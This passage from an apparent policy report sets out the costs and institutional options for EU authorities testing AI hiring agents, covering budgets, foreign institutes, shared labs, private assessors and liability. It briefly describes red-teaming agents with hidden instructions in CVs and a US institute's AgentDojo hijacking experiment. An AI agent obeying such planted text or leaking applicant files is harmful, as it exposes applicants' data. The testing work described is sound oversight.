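| Hours to build the test environment | 240 | 800 |
| Hours to write CVs and hidden instructions | 120 | 300 |
| Hours to carry out runs and repair faults | 120 | 400 |
| Hours to read traces and check scores | 120 | 400 |
| Hours to report and answer the provider | 120 | 300 |
| **Total hours** | **800** | **2,400** |

The low case costs less because it accepts weaker evidence. Each pair of recruitments in it includes ten pairs of CVs, although rankings from the same recruitment are not fully independent. It covers one kind of leak, while the high case covers three. After an update, the low case includes only a quick check, whereas the high case includes 590 runs each of the old and new versions.

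| Cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | €54,100 | €324,500 |
| Use of the agent | €1,000 | €60,000 |
| Computers, accounts and secure storage | €2,000 | €20,000 |
| Outside expert to check the test | €2,500 (5 days at €500) | €20,000 (20 days at €1,000) |
| **Total** | **€59,600** | **€424,500** |

Staff account for 91 percent of the low total and 76 percent of the high one, so cheaper AI models would save relatively little. A ready-made test environment would save more, taking about €16,000 off the low total and €108,000 off the high one. Neither total includes office space or litigation, and a determined provider could make litigation cost more than the test.

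### The cost of twenty agents a year

A regular programme can reuse its mailboxes, invented people and scoring software. The low case assumes this reuse halves the staff hours per agent, and the high case assumes it cuts them by a third. Both cases add permanent staff to maintain the environments, write new tasks and follow incident reports. Each agent gets one retest after an update.

| Annual cost | Low case | High case |
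|---|---|---|
| Permanent core | €433,000 (4 posts) | €1,731,000 (8 posts) |
| Shared computers and secure rooms | €100,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Staff time for 20 tests | €541,000 (5 posts) | €4,326,000 (20 posts) |
| Runs, accounts and outside checks | €110,000 | €2,000,000 |
| **Total** | **€1.2 million** | **€9.1 million** |

The average cost per agent is €59,000 in the low case and €453,000 in the high case, about the same as for a single test. Reuse saves money on each agent, but the core and the shared equipment cost about as much as it saves. In return, the authority has secret tasks and working environments ready when a complaint arrives.

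Retesting every agent four times a year instead of once would add about €170,000 in the low case, if each extra retest took 60 runs and a week of one person's time. The low case requires nine posts, about half the number planned for all AI market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur. The high case requires 28, more than the total planned there.

### Britain, the United States and France

Three governments already pay for bodies that do similar work.

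| Body | Staff | Budget | Examples of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Evaluations of more than 30 models by the end of 2025; the free testing software Inspect |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably a few dozen at most in 2025 | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models; experiments on hijacking agents |
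| France's INESIA | Works through the staff of its member bodies | Mostly within those bodies' budgets | Participation in the 2025 international tests of agents |

INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, began in January 2025 without its own legal entity. It brings together the cybersecurity agency, the research institute Inria, the data scientists of PEReN, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. This arrangement is probably the easiest of the three to copy, since most countries have a metrology laboratory and a computer science institute. But its members keep their own jobs and managers, so a regulator with an urgent case may have to wait.

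In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, showed why testers need to keep writing new tests. It used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces for testing whether hostile text can hijack an agent. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11 percent of attempts. The institute then developed new attacks with British testers, and the strongest of these succeeded in 81 percent. An authority that used only the published attacks would have thought the agent far safer than it was.

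The British institute costs many times more than even the high-case programme, but it also does research and looks for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A regulator doesn't need to copy all of that to test a hiring agent. None of the three can order a company to correct a product, so an enforcement authority would have to adopt their findings and defend them.

### A team in every authority

Supporters of separate teams can argue that testing is the best way to learn how agents fail. An official who has watched fifty runs go wrong will read a provider's test report more critically. A local team can also start testing the day a complaint arrives, in the applicant's language, without asking another body to prioritize it. A provider can prepare for one laboratory's habits much more easily than for those of 27 independent teams, which will also make different mistakes.

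The main objection to the programme above is duplication. Even if only one authority in each member state had its permanent core and shared equipment, the 27 authorities would together spend €14 million to €74 million a year before testing any agents. Fetic says Germany may have 100 or more AI market surveillance authorities, while Spain and Poland each have a single central one. A hundred German teams would cost €53 million a year at the low rate, and there probably aren't enough specialists to staff them.

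### A shared EU laboratory

One laboratory could maintain one set of environments and a large pool of secret tasks for all national authorities, so Luxembourg would get tests of the same quality as Germany. Its staff would see agents from every sector, and a method that had survived one legal challenge would be easier to defend in the next. The laboratory could also be more independent than a private one, because the rules for EU testing facilities bar it from working for companies.

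*Article 84* requires the European Commission to designate testing support structures, which would be laboratories of this kind. The Commission does not appear to have designated any by early December 2026, and the July amendment did not change the article.

In February 2024, before the Act was in force, the European Commission offered €1.5 million for a pilot that would test some AI systems, train inspectors, and produce a validated set of test procedures. It expected to sign the grant agreement in February 2025. The Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* lists the call as closed, but no winner or results appear to be public.

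That €1.5 million would pay for about 15 months of the low-case programme, or two months of the high-case one. The EU and its member states have put far more into facilities where developers can try out AI and robots before selling them. According to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, their budgets are €40–60 million per project and more than €220 million in total. They include physical sites for farming, health care and cities, so they cost more than simulated mailboxes.

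Inspectors may be able to borrow from existing testing facilities. RISE's *Capacity building for a more effective AI regulation* describes a Swedish research project to identify the tools and processes that the country's market surveillance authorities need for testing AI, and suggests that these facilities could help develop them. But inspectors should be careful about running a secret test at a facility where the agent's provider is also a customer.

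A shared laboratory could become a bottleneck. If authorities in 27 countries each send it two agents, it would have 54 cases and have to decide which ones to delay. Providers would also become familiar with its methods, and one flaw in its scoring could undermine cases across the EU. Article 84 allows for several structures, so the Commission could designate two or three that check each other's results.

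### The AI Office with outside auditors

Centralising testing in the AI Office would put the testers in the body that already has the legal powers and the knowledge of models. The office can examine a model together with the model developer's own agents. Many agents run on the same few large models. If the office finds that one of these models often obeys hidden instructions, it can press the developer for a fix that helps every company using that model.

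The office can also bring in extra people for a large case without hiring them permanently. Article 75a(7), reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets it appoint independent outside experts and auditors, and investigative teams from national authorities that agree. The office already buys technical help through a €9 million tender that includes its agent evaluation contract (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*).

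*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announces about 40 enforcement posts for 2027, subject to the budget. The technical profiles cover agents and prompt injection, and the tasks include joint investigations with member states. But the posts also include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The first contracts last one year and can be extended to a maximum of six, so testers may have to leave soon after learning how the environments work. This fits poorly with the preamble to the July amendment, which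 calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise.

The greater problem is that the office doesn't supervise the hiring agent. Lawmakers would have to change the division of powers, or the office would have to help national authorities with their cases. Its priorities also lie outside hiring. Breached.company reports that an EU action plan provides for a new capacity to assess advanced models for cybersecurity risks before they enter the market, and a platform for testing AI in simulated environments. A simulated hospital network, for example, would be of little use for testing whether a hiring agent marks down applicants with foreign names.

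Test results may also be hard to reuse. Information that the office collects under Article 75a may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. An equality body that wants to use the office's bias test results in a discrimination case could therefore face a dispute over whether it is allowed to.

### Private assessors and provider-run tests

Private testing can grow with the market, and the companies that profit from agents pay for it. Notified bodies already assess products such as medical devices, and a provider's own engineers can access logs and settings that an outside team might wait months to get. With private testing, a small authority would only have to check the assessors' work and repeat some of their tests.

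EU law already uses outside bodies to test some systems before they go on sale. When a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office needs outside assessment, the amended Article 75(1e) requires the Commission to entrust the tests to notified bodies. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task if the body does it badly. The hiring agent doesn't need this assessment, but an authority could still contract a similar body to test it.

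The AI Office can also make a provider's promises binding under the new Article 75b. A provider under investigation could offer to run an agreed set of tests after every major update, with officials present. The office could reopen the case if the provider broke its promise or had given misleading information, and could also fine it for breaking the promise.

Assessors may try to please whoever chooses and pays them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked.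 These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

An authority could copy that arrangement. Providers would pay into a fund, the authority would choose the assessor by lot, and a second team would repeat a few of the runs at little cost. This would be much better than letting the provider choose the assessor, though some conflicts of interest would remain, since an assessor might hope for consulting work from the provider later.

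### Borrowing experts and recovering costs

Authorities can also get help from the EU's scientific panel. Its 60 members serve for two years, and their work includes evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If each member gave 20 days a year, the panel would supply 1,200 days, or six full-time posts. That would be enough to review test designs and advise on difficult cases, but not to run tests for 27 countries.

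Member states may have to pay for this advice. The amended Article 69 sets the fee at the rate the Commission pays, so a small country doesn't pay more for the same expert. But an authority with no budget for outside advice may still decide to go without it.

Many people who know how to test agents have worked for the companies that build them, so a ban on anyone with industry experience would leave too few candidates. A more practical rule would keep experts away from cases about recent employers, clients and their direct competitors. The European Commission can dismiss panel members who no longer meet its independence requirements and replace them from a reserve list (European Commission, 2025). It also invited experts to a 2026 workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators whom model providers hire.

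Regulators can recover some of their costs from providers that break the rules. The AI Office may reclaim all its supervision and enforcement costs, including staff and equipment, in cases of non-compliance, while its fines go to the EU's general budget. National authorities can recover testing costs if their state allows it. If eight of the twenty agents in the low-case programme broke the rules and their providers paid the direct costs, the authority would recover about €260,000, or 22 percent of its spending.

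Recovering costs from firms whose agents fail is a poor way to fund a permanent testing team. The team's income would fall in a year when most agents passed, even though the tests had been just as useful. The team would also have a reason to choose agents it expected to fail and to call borderline results breaches. A fixed budget, with recovered costs going to the treasury, avoids both problems.

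### Can documents, logs and liability do the job?

Some people would spend this money differently, arguing that the provider knows its agent best and that logs from 10,000 real recruitments cover situations testers would not think of. If companies must keep good records and pay for the harm they cause, they have a strong reason to test their own products. Officials could then read the results and run an agent themselves only in rare disputes.

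This argument is persuasive for failures that leave a clear record and that the victim notices. If a hiring agent emails an applicant's file to a stranger, the log shows the address, and the company may face a claim under data protection law. An official who searches real logs for such emails may find a leak faster than one who runs 300 simulations.

Bias is harder to detect from logs, because real applicants differ in many ways and the logs contain no matched pairs. Liability rules also offer little protection against it. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed job interview. A rejected applicant could sue under equality law, but only if she suspected discrimination. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss considers AI liability neglected,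 and that other members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act.

The AI Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but a complaint can take longer than that to reach the right authority, and the logs may have been deleted by then. A small provider may have too little money to pay for the harm it causes, which gives it less reason to prevent that harm.

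Documents and logs can reduce the number of tests an authority needs to run, but they can't replace all of them. An authority that tests twenty agents a year, some chosen at random, can also check whether the providers' files on those agents are accurate. Providers that know their agents could be tested have a reason to keep accurate files.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

Language models can already do some of the work, such as writing two hundred plausible CVs, building simple websites and searching traces for suspicious actions. If they halved the hours needed to build the environment, write the material and read traces, they would save about €16,000 in the low case and €101,000 in the high case, roughly a quarter of each total.

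Larger savings would require AI to decide what to test and judge whether the result is sound, but the results from METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations and from AuditBench's AI investigator suggest that it isn't ready. Analysis by AI can also be expensive. The API credits that outside investigators used to study the Hugging Face attack cost almost as much as the whole high-case test.

Automated testing also creates a new dependence on the companies under supervision. If an official uses a commercial model to write the secret tasks, those tasks pass through the provider's servers. If the judge and the hiring agent run on the same model, both may overlook the same fault. The authority could reduce these risks by running an open-weight model on its own computers, even if that model were less capable.

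AI may quickly get better at reading agent traces, so an authority shouldn't hire ten people to do it for the next twenty years. Someone should still check a sample by hand, and in a legal dispute an official has to explain the method and answer for its mistakes.

### What sector regulators know

A central laboratory might find that a foreign name lowers an applicant's place in an AI agent's ranking by two on average. A labour inspector would ask how employers use the ranking. If they interview the top ten, an applicant who falls from 10th to 12th loses an interview, while one who falls from 140th to 142nd is probably unaffected. The inspector would therefore want most of the test CVs to be strong enough to rank near the cut-off.

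Local knowledge also makes the test realistic. Someone who knows warehouse recruitment can tell whether a forklift certificate is essential or just useful, and whether a two-year gap on a CV is unusual. A Latvian official knows which surnames suggest that an applicant belongs to the country's Russian-speaking minority. A laboratory in another country might choose the wrong names and miss bias against that minority.

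A medical inspector can judge which of an agent's mistakes would endanger a patient, and a bank supervisor knows which payments a second employee normally has to approve. In its letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government accepts that supervisors need to know the context in which people use a system, and expects the data protection authority to make agreements with sector regulators.

Test environments, secret tasks and specialist staff are expensive to maintain and easy to share, so they belong in a shared laboratory. The sector regulator should choose the agent, describe how people use it in practice and help to set the pass criteria before the first run. The regulator also needs at least one person who understands tests well enough to question the laboratory's design. Otherwise, the laboratory may carefully test something that doesn't matter to any applicant.
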